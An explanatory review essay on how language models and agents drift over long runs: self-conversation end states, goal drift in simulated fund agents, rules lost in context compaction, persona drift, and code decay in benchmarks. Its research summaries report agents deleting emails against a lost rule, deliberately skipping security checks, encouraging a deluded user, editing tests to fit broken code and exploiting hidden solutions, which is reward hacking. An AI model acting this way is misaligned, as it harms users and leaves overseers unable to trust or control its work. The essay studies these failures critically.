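The blissful state also appears in models other than Claude. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models, using a prompt that gave them freedom to explore. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the state within the first half and stayed there, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judge, assigning each conversation to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. The results may be biased because the judge was one of the models under test, and because a scale designed around bliss may lead a judge to find it too readily.

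The same study found that most models gave safer answers to harmful questions after these conversations, and the gains were larger when the conversation had ended in bliss. But the blissful conversations mostly came from different models than the others, so the larger gains may be due to the model rather than the bliss. DeepSeek V4 Flash also gave safer answers after a conversation about arithmetic, which suggests that much of the effect has nothing to do with spirituality.

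### Does each model have its own end state?

Ko and Geiping tried to measure these end states instead of judging them by eye. They had two copies of the same model argue opposite sides of 20 topics, such as zoos and the four-day week. Most debates lasted 20 turns. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and subtracted the average for the topic. Each model's final replies then form a cloud of points.

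Their separation score is the average squared distance between a model's points and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance between the model's points and their own centre. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Ko and Geiping conclude that each model has its own end region.

The score can't support that conclusion because it can never fall below 1. The average squared distance between two clouds equals the spread of the first cloud plus the average squared distance of the second cloud's points from the first one's centre. The score divides this sum by the first cloud's spread, so it equals 1 plus a term that can't be negative. Two models with the same final replies would score 2.

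An appendix to the paper reports a stricter score without the extra 1. It is below 1 for four of the eight models: Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5. For each of these, another model's final replies were on average closer to the centre of the cloud than the model's own replies.

There is better evidence for model-specific habits elsewhere in the paper. The debates started in a similar place and moved apart by model, and a few that were rerun with different random seeds ended in similar places. Final replies also clustered by model, weakly but more than expected by chance. But an attractor should draw different starting points together. Between the first turn and the last, the spread of a model's replies across topics shrank for only three of the eight models and grew for the other five. "Tendency" seems a better word than "attractor" for what most of these models showed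 over 20 turns.

When different models debated each other, some changed more than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it would have with a copy of itself and 1 means it ended where its partner would have, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.67. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more, which suggests that one model's habit can spread to every agent in a group.

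### What explains the end states?

Ko and Geiping discuss an explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of its partner's leanings. This is much like the toy model with a small *a* and a large *b*. The explanation predicts that the final theme is already slightly overrepresented in a model's first replies, that it grows gradually, and that outside text slows its growth. But amplification can't apply to every leaning. When Ko and Geiping let copies discuss a topic without assigned sides, the copies' reported opinions settled at a steady level instead of becoming increasingly extreme.

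Repetition may also come from the model's persona. Developers train a model to play a helpful assistant, but that character is only loosely defined when there is nobody to assist, so the model may fall back on whatever manner its training reinforced most. If so, giving it a different role should change the behaviour it settles into. In the February conversations, one copy sometimes played a human user. The Claude pair still ended with long, affectionate goodbyes, and the Grok pair escalated to capital letters and emoji about video games and fantasy football. The role changed what the models talked about more than how they talked. This is only weak evidence against the persona explanation because there were few such conversations.

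A conversation between two assistants is also unlike most of a model's assistant training, so the model might return to patterns from its pre-training, the earlier stage in which it learned to continue ordinary text. If so, assistant training should reduce the loops, and any that remain should resemble text from the internet.

OLMo is an open model whose developers release checkpoints from each stage of training, which allows a rough test of how each stage affects repetition. In the February conversations, early checkpoints from its assistant training repeated safety advice and added one postscript after another. By the end of its training on example answers, all five conversations fell into word-for-word cycles, many consisting of offers to help. The next stage, training on preferences between answers, made the conversations much more varied. Late in reinforcement learning, four of five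 conversations became meditative and nearly silent, but the final model's conversations shared no single pattern.

A return to pre-training can't be the main cause of the loops in OLMo, because offers to help are an assistant's phrases and the loops changed with every stage of assistant training. Five conversations per checkpoint are too few to conclude much more. Bliss appears in models from four companies, which suggests a shared source. That source could be similar pre-training text or similar assistant training.

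Amplified bias is compatible with either of the other explanations, because it explains how a leaning grows, while persona and pre-training explain where it comes from. An experiment like the one Sinha and colleagues ran on errors could help tell the explanations apart. Researchers could write conversation histories in which none, a quarter or half of the messages mention gratitude, and count how often the model's next message does. That would measure *a* and *b* directly. They could then keep the histories fixed and change the model's role, which should change the count a great deal if the persona explanation is right.

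## Do agents lose their goals and rules over time?

An agent can write varied, sensible text even after it has stopped following its instructions. Rath's simulation, which used no real agents, produced the often-repeated figure that this reduces task success by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. Rath modelled 847 workflows with assumed behaviour for older models such as GPT-4, and the simulation's settings determined which answers were correct. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath separated stable workflows from drifting ones using a score that included how often a human had to step in, and then reported that humans stepped in three times as often in the drifting ones.

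Measuring goal drift in a real agent takes a task where each action clearly serves one goal or another.

### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, sets its goal as either maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies it invests in. Every stock serves one goal at the expense of the other. Each step is a financial quarter in which the agent reads its messages and then trades. Emails and news articles put pressure on the agent with arguments for the other goal, but never contain an order to switch.

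The researchers compared each run with an undisturbed one and calculated two scores, neither of which can fall below zero:

- Drift through actions is the drop in the share of available money that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.
- Drift through inaction is the rise in the share of the fund that remains in the wrong stocks at the end. It applies when the agent should have sold stocks it already held.

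The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per condition. After 30 quarters of pressure, agents with a plainly worded profit goal had action scores between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human manager whose clients kept writing about pollution might also start to consider it.

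In a harder version, the researchers told the agent to minimise emissions, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 quarters, or up to about 91,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. Drift grew with the length of this phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested new money wrongly in 240 runs. The paper's description of its adherence in the hardest setting as nearly perfect is true only of its purchases. After 64 quarters and with pressure added, its inaction score was 0.72, so on average at least 72% of the fund was still in stocks it should have sold.

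The agent's record of its own behaviour seems to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues cleared the context but left the fund's holdings in place, drift no longer grew with the length of the temporary phase. Replacing that phase with a meaningless message of the same length also produced much less drift in most cases, so distance from the instruction can't explain much of the drift. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic, where a model continues the pattern in its own history.

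### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the same fund to newer models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all kept to a profit goal through 30 quarters of pressure, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten quarters, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. This is similar to a company upgrading the model behind an agent halfway through a job.

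Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 still did so when the inherited history included a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters.

A model that takes over a run receives the fund's existing holdings as well as the earlier text. In the 32-quarter test, models generally invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks, which Menon and colleagues count as drift. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the system prompt said that existing holdings were part of the budget. The wording made little difference to most of the other models. All the takeovers in the pressure test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might change which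 models resist.

Recovery was easier in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. After taking over under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. The score also counts any departure from the rule as drift, although an agent that puts a dying patient first may be objecting to the rule.

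Changing the system prompt during a run didn't always redirect the agent. After 15 quarters of pursuing profit, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently ignored a new emissions goal. Claude with reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

### Rules that disappear from the context

In the fund experiments, the current goal was always in the system prompt. A rule that a user gives in an ordinary message can disappear. If the harness truncates the history, it usually removes the oldest messages first, and these often include the original instructions. If it compacts the history, the rule survives only if the summary includes it.

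Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message prompted it to carry on, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had omitted the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

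Two other studies also separate the effect of compaction from the effect of losing the rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested limits on what agents were authorised to do. The share of runs in which agents broke the rule was:

| Study | Full history | Compacted, rule kept | Compacted, rule lost |
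|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0% | 8% | 37% |
| Chen | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| *The Missing Boundary* | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Compaction does little harm here if the rule survives. The last column varies so much because agents that don't know the rule are more likely to take some forbidden actions than others. Chen's agents took the forbidden action 47% of the time when nobody had given them a rule. Emailing an outside lawyer, for example, is normal, helpful behaviour unless the company forbids it.

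The model that writes an agent's summaries can matter more than the model that acts on them. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 47% of runs with its own summaries and in 7% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large.

Chen also found that compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 points for common safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Models learn these norms in training, but a company-specific rule, such as a spending limit, appears only in the context. Rules in the system message were unaffected because harnesses usually don't compact that message.

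These scenarios were short, and their summaries were deliberately tight. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied stronger agents on tasks lasting hours. In one task, the agent has to rebuild a program and may not copy the original, wrap it in new code or use the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness's instructions were to keep constraints.

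A rule that drops out of one summary is unlikely to return in the next, so losses probably do accumulate. But the averages also combine different models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. If the models that omit more rules also compact more often, they will produce more of the late summaries, and the average will rise even if no single model gets worse.

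Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got about the same test scores however early the harness compacted their history, because an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files. But it can't recover a rule that was only in a deleted message, and test scores don't reveal that loss.

Real coding sessions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues identified 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 6% of descriptions of what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Overall, they kept 81% of instructions, while Wang and colleagues report an average of only 17%. Neither figure is a general rate, and the lower one comes mostly from inserting unrelated rules into very long transcripts and summarising them with smaller models.

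Agents also sometimes break rules they haven't lost. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context.

### Rules that are present but outweighed

Coding agents can abandon a rule even when it remains in the system prompt throughout. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 tasks on the code of a payment service. The rule was to save time by trusting a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations, while the code contained comments in favour of checking. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task, and a second model that read the transcripts judged these violations deliberate. When the rule was to check and the comments favoured trusting the stored login, GPT-5 mini hardly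 ever skipped the check.

The rule was still in place, so GPT-5 mini seems to have given it less weight than security. This may not count as a failure of memory or judgement, since some of the comments looked like formal security or legal notices. But anyone who can edit the code could manipulate an agent by writing such a comment. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the rule in this test, although both broke rules in others.

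Agents can also follow a rule less often over time even when no one argues against it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules near the start of a debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Two of the other three models with comparable data showed the same difference, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout.

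Gamage attributes the decline to attention spread over a growing context. Agents copying their own earlier replies may also contribute. Each reply with an incident number gives the agent another example to imitate, whereas a ban leaves a visible example only when the agent breaks it. The rules tested were about style, so the rates may not apply to bans on leaking passwords.

The same forbidden action can therefore have different causes. Checking the text the model received will show whether the rule was missing. If the rule was present, repeating it may not be enough, because the agent may have a reason for ignoring it.

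*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail to follow its plan: commitment drift, where it abandons the plan, and binding drift, where it keeps the plan but confuses what the plan refers to. For example, an agent that planned to discount the blue mugs might forget the discount (commitment drift) or discount the blue plates instead (binding drift).

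Arjmandi built an agent for simple computer games in which ordinary code stored the plan and tracked the objects. Removing the stored plan raised the abandonment score from 0.00 to 1.00, the maximum, while confusion stayed at zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score compares the agent's actions with a plan that the program worked out in the background and never showed the agent, which therefore had little chance of following it. Only two of the three runs without a stored plan produced a score, and both came from one game. Binding drift never appeared, because the code always handled the aiming. The agents also completed no levels in 52 runs. The distinction between the two kinds of drift is useful, but the experiment doesn't show how often either happens in an agent that can complete its task.

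### Drifting out of the assistant's character

A model can also drift from the character its developers trained it to have. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Each model answered the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and as its usual self. Averaging the model's activations in each role gave one point per role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these points to the average activations for the model's usual self. A reply's position along this direction shows how much the model is behaving like an assistant.

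The researchers then had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen assured an increasingly deluded user that they were "touching the edges of something real".

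This movement may not be cumulative. The user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall on the axis, but a poor predictor of how far it would move from the previous reply. When Qwen was playing a dealer in inside information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the assistant's range. Coding agents mostly get such requests, so they may drift less in this way. However, these conversations lasted only 15 turns, far fewer than most long runs.

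To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the model's activation, *v* the direction of the axis, *p* the position of *h* along it and *τ* the minimum, then whenever *p* is below *τ* the activation becomes

h + (τ − p) × v

For example, if the minimum is 10 and a reply is at 4, the method adds 6 units in the assistant's direction. It leaves replies above the minimum alone. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama this way cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to make a model misbehave by giving it a role. It did not lower the models' scores on four tests of ability. The evidence for longer conversations is a handful of replayed examples, in which the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and isolation. None of the models tested was a frontier or reasoning model.

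The results may also help explain why conversations between copies of a model sometimes turn blissful. Pushing the models far from the assistant's end of the axis often produced mystical, theatrical language. This fits the idea that conversations turn blissful when the assistant persona weakens, but the study didn't measure a model's position on the axis while it talked to a copy of itself.

### Does tedious work change an agent's views?

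*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether working conditions can change the opinions an agent expresses. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C", a team member who summarised technical documents. A manager either accepted the work quickly or rejected adequate summaries five or six times without saying what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and whether underperforming workers might be shut down. They then surveyed the agents' political attitudes.

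The agents given repetitive work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The shift was 2–5% on a seven-point scale, or at most about a third of a point (Minty, *Minty's Week in AI*, 2026). For Claude it was as large as 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the usual convention. Because the shift was small in points, this suggests that Claude's answers normally varied very little. Claude also became more supportive of redistribution and trade unions, while the other two models did not, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026). The agents' pay and how politely they were treated made little difference.

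Part of the change may be the agent describing its situation accurately, since an agent that has just had good work rejected six times has some grounds for calling the system unfair. The agent may also be imitating the frustrated workers who appear often in its training text. Hall and Nguyen do not claim that the agents are conscious, and the survey measured what the agents said, not whether they worked less faithfully.

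The agents also wrote notes for their successors, and some passed the attitude on. In one note, a Gemini agent advised a future worker to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

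## Does work that agents build on get worse?

The Gemini agent's note could influence a future worker, even one that started with an empty context window. Agents also leave behind code, scripts and data files, and later agents build on them. Restarting an agent doesn't remove faults in the work it inherits, just as deleting a step from an agent's history doesn't correct the prices on a shop's website. Badly structured code is harder to notice than a wrong price, because a program can keep giving right answers while it becomes harder to change.

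### A function patched five times

Suppose an agent writes a function that calculates a shop's delivery charge. At first, the shop charges a flat fee, and delivery is free for orders over £50. Over the next few months, the owner asks for an island surcharge, free delivery for members, a fee for fragile goods, a holiday offer and a second carrier for heavy parcels. Each time, a new agent adds a few more conditions to the same function.

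Every change works and every test passes, but whether a member on an island now pays for delivery of a vase depends on the order of the lines of code. No test covers that case because no request mentioned it. If the owner then wants the charge shown on the basket page too, an agent may copy the whole function, and every later price change will have to be made in two places. Tests check outputs for the cases someone thought of, not how hard the next change will be.

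Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measure this kind of decay in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of branches in a function. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose the delivery function starts with 11 lines and a complexity of 2, and each patch adds five lines and two branches. After five patches it has 36 lines, a complexity of 12 and a mass of 72. If the rest of the program has a mass of 36, erosion is 72/108, or 0.67. Erosion was still zero after the fourth patch, because the function's complexity was exactly 10. The measure can therefore jump in a small program. Splitting the function into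 three simpler ones would bring erosion back to zero without changing the program's output.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful coding patterns, such as a variable used only once.

### Agents extending their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous one, but none of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program should do, and the agent cannot see the tests. One problem first asks for a tool that searches Python files, then for JavaScript and C++ support, and later for three more languages. An agent that builds Python into its search logic will have to rewrite much of that code to support the others.

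Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase reflects larger programs, but erosion is measured as a share, so size alone doesn't explain its rise. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, it repeated the same two branches for each of seven options.

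For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects maintained by people. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public leaderboard, adds results for later models:

| Code | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
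| GPT-5.5, told to avoid slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Later models write less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the human average. Erosion in their code has not clearly improved, ranging from 0.47 to 0.79 among the newest Claude and GPT models, depending partly on reasoning effort. The leaderboard gives only averages over all checkpoints, so it can't show whether these models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

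Erosion was similar across the human projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks, which makes the difference in level between agents' code and human code fairly convincing. Erosion also grew five times as fast per checkpoint in agents' code as per sampled commit (a saved change) in the human projects. This difference in speed is less convincing, because a checkpoint adds a major feature to a small new program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large old one.

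### Does worse structure lead to more failures?

No model solved a whole problem, and the pass rate for tests of the main features fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The decaying code may be one cause, and harder requirements at later checkpoints may be another. To separate the two, researchers would have to give agents the same late specification with well-structured starting code, much as Zhao restarted his arithmetic chains from a correct value. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately never replaced an agent's code, so their study has no such comparison.

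Their appendix suggests that erosion has little immediate effect. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was only −0.018, while the number of lines of code was a better predictor, at −0.212. Erosion was associated with a slightly higher cost for the next checkpoint. Problems with at most eight checkpoints may be too short for bad structure to do much harm, but the benchmark doesn't show that it would in longer ones.

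One prompt told agents to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and other signs of "slop". This prompt lowered erosion by 34–58% and verbosity by 28–36% in the three GPT models tested, and brought GPT-5.5's erosion below the human average. The high levels therefore partly reflect what agents are asked to do, since the standard prompt only told them to solve the problem. However, quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint in two of the three models. The prompt also named several of the habits that the measures penalise, and the cleaner code didn't pass more tests. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of checkpoints with this prompt, compared with 14.8% with the standard one.

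Other assessments of quality may give different results. GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion of the 15 models, but it did badly on Senior SWE-Bench, which also assesses the design of a solution. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks on basic checks but only 15.9% when design was included. Claude Fable 5 solved fewer tasks on basic checks (46.5%) but more when design was included (29.1%).

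### When the session never resets

SlopCodeBench keeps the code but clears the conversation. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) instead kept the conversation, giving agents a series of separate tasks in one session. They compared each result with the same model's result on the same task in a fresh session.

In GAIA2, the agent is a personal assistant on a simulated phone and does up to 20 tasks in a row. Its files, notes, messages and contacts carry over from one task to the next. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent resolves up to 40 issues in one software project. The researchers restored the correct version of the code before each issue, so only the conversation and the agent's own folder carried over.

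Across two GAIA2 task sets and SWE-Bench Pro, the average scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their results in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's average fell by 5.9 points. But the share of tasks that a model solved in every run fell in eight of nine combinations of model and task set. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, while the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

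An average can hide this loss. Suppose a model solves one task in three runs out of three and another in one out of three. If it later solves each in two out of three, its average is still 67%, but it no longer solves either task every time. Reliability probably falls because each run reaches a task with a different history, which adds variation.

All three models also did less work per task, writing 20–60% fewer tokens. On GAIA2 the drop began at the second task, long before the context window could fill up. Some of the drop was sensible, since an agent that already knows a project needn't explore it again. In other cases the agent skipped something it needed. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with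 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked they had everything. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

DeepSeek v4 Pro made 542 edits to existing test files when it worked through the software issues in sequence and 56 when it did them separately. Froger and colleagues attribute the difference to the model making broad, careless changes and then altering the tests to fit them. In a faulty pilot run, which they excluded, agents discovered that the project's hidden history contained the solutions, and by the third task they were solving everything. Agents in fresh sessions never used the hidden history, because each reset erased what they had found. A persistent session can therefore spread reward hacking as well as useful knowledge.

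Keeping more of the history made the results worse. With a million-token window, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro than it did in a fresh session, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower, and DeepSeek scored 15.1 points lower. A very small window also made results worse, because agents lost information they still needed.

### What training recovers

Froger and colleagues then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a small Meta model, to work in persistent sessions. The model started from sessions with about 100,000 tokens of history and continued each one through six more tasks. Only about a quarter of the tasks in those histories had succeeded. The model's reward for each task depended mostly on how well it did that task and partly on how well it did the later ones.

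The training contained no programming tasks, but it helped on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Training | Fresh sessions | In sequence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | 20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | 21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 |
| Six tasks after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 |

Practice with a long, messy history accounts for almost all the improvement. Training on six tasks in a row added little accuracy, but the model used 21–41% fewer tokens than after practice with the history alone. It also went back to checking its work, spending 2.7 turns per task on tests instead of about 1.1.

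Rewarding the model for later tasks should encourage it to leave things in good order, but removing that part of the reward made only a small difference. The training may have taught the model to handle what it inherits more than to improve what it leaves behind. It is unclear whether stronger models would benefit as much, since they had much less to recover.

### Programs of a million lines

Decay hasn't stopped agents from building very large programs. Their builders reported these figures:

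| Project | Lines of code | Time | Cost | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | 99% on most compiler test suites |
| Cursor's web browser | Over 1 million | About a week | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI's internal product | About 1 million | 5 months | Not given | Not given |
| Bun, moved to a new language | About 1 million | Under 2 weeks | About $165,000 | 100% of existing tests |

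The compiler, which turns C code into machine code, is the best documented of the new programs. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in nearly 2,000 sessions, each with a fresh context. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, though it uses GCC, an established compiler, for one stage. Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, reviewed the code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation", as quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*.

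The compiler also shows how such a project can stall. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke existing ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests and assigned one agent to merge duplicate code. He still couldn't fix several known defects, such as the compiler producing programs that run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisation switched off. Every session started with a fresh context, so context build-up across sessions can't explain the problem. The obstacle was either the code itself or, as Carlini suspects, the limits of the model.

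Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, ran hundreds of agents at once to write a web browser. Its chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, found obvious faults in how it displayed pages. Cursor's own account, also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin), says the agents still needed "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". Without test results, the browser is better evidence of how much code agents can produce than of how good that code is.

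Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, had the strongest checks. Agents translated it from the language Zig into Rust, so they could consult the old code and use its tests to check the new code. Anthropic, which owns Bun, reports 19 new faults after the change, all since fixed. Development then continued, and Willison (2026) notes a claim that the next stable version, released in August, fixed over 2,900 issues.

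The method also limited how much later work built on earlier mistakes. When reviewers kept finding the same mistake, the team changed the translation rules and regenerated the affected files instead of patching them. In another project, which produced 165,000 lines, an Anthropic developer threw away the agents' entire output twice and kept the third version. Discarding and regenerating code works well for a translation, but is much harder when nobody has a complete specification of what the program should do.

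### Cleaning up faster than the mess grows

OpenAI's product is closer to ordinary software development, because people used it while agents kept changing it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that Codex copied patterns already in the code, including poor ones. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, except that the examples are in the files and so remain after a restart. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until that became too much work. They then wrote their standards into automatic checks and had agents look for violations regularly.

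A calculation with invented numbers shows why regular cleanup matters. Suppose agents add ten badly structured functions a week, and a weekly cleanup then fixes a fifth of all those present. The number of bad functions levels off at 40, whereas without cleanup it would reach 200 after 20 weeks. If each bad function also leads agents to write 0.1 more every week, the number levels off at about 67. If each leads to 0.25 more, the number keeps growing despite the cleanup. Whether the code stabilises or keeps getting worse can therefore depend on how much the same agents copy bad code and how much they clean up.

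HumanLayer, a startup that makes tools for supervising coding agents, let lightly supervised agents work on a program for three or four months and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. They didn't, and the company abandoned all 30,000 to 40,000 lines, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*. HumanLayer benefits commercially from this story, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor do from theirs. OpenAI's program was far larger and still in use after five months, but Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know whether the program's structure will hold up over years.

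## Does a model trained on its own output collapse?

Bad code in a project affects an agent only while the agent can read it. If developers use that code to train the next model, its flaws can end up in the weights and affect every later run. Researchers fear that repeating this loop over many generations will cause model collapse, in which each model loses some of the variety and accuracy of the one before. This could happen even if nobody makes a mistake, as a very simple version of the loop shows.

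### A bell curve that copies itself

Suppose the model is just a normal distribution, or bell curve, described by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). In each round, the model generates *n* numbers, and their mean and variance define the next model.

The mean of the *n* numbers usually differs a little from the mean of the curve that produced them. The numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the curve's, so their variance tends to come out too low. On average it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each round, so after *t* rounds

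share of variance left = (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, chains keep on average about 37% of their variance after 100 rounds and almost none after 1,000. A few chains that keep much more variance than the rest raise this average, and a typical chain keeps only about 13% after 100 rounds.

Statisticians usually correct for the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. That keeps the average variance across chains constant, but a typical chain's variance still shrinks to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original.

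Rare cases disappear first. At the start, about 1 number in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about 1 in 3 million will be that high. The share of numbers more than one original standard deviation above the mean falls only from 16% to 5%.

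Text can lose rare phrases in a similar way. A phrase that appears in 1% of documents has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, compared with less than 1 in 30,000 for a phrase that appears in 10%. A model that learned only from that sample could not recover the missing phrase.

### Keeping the old data

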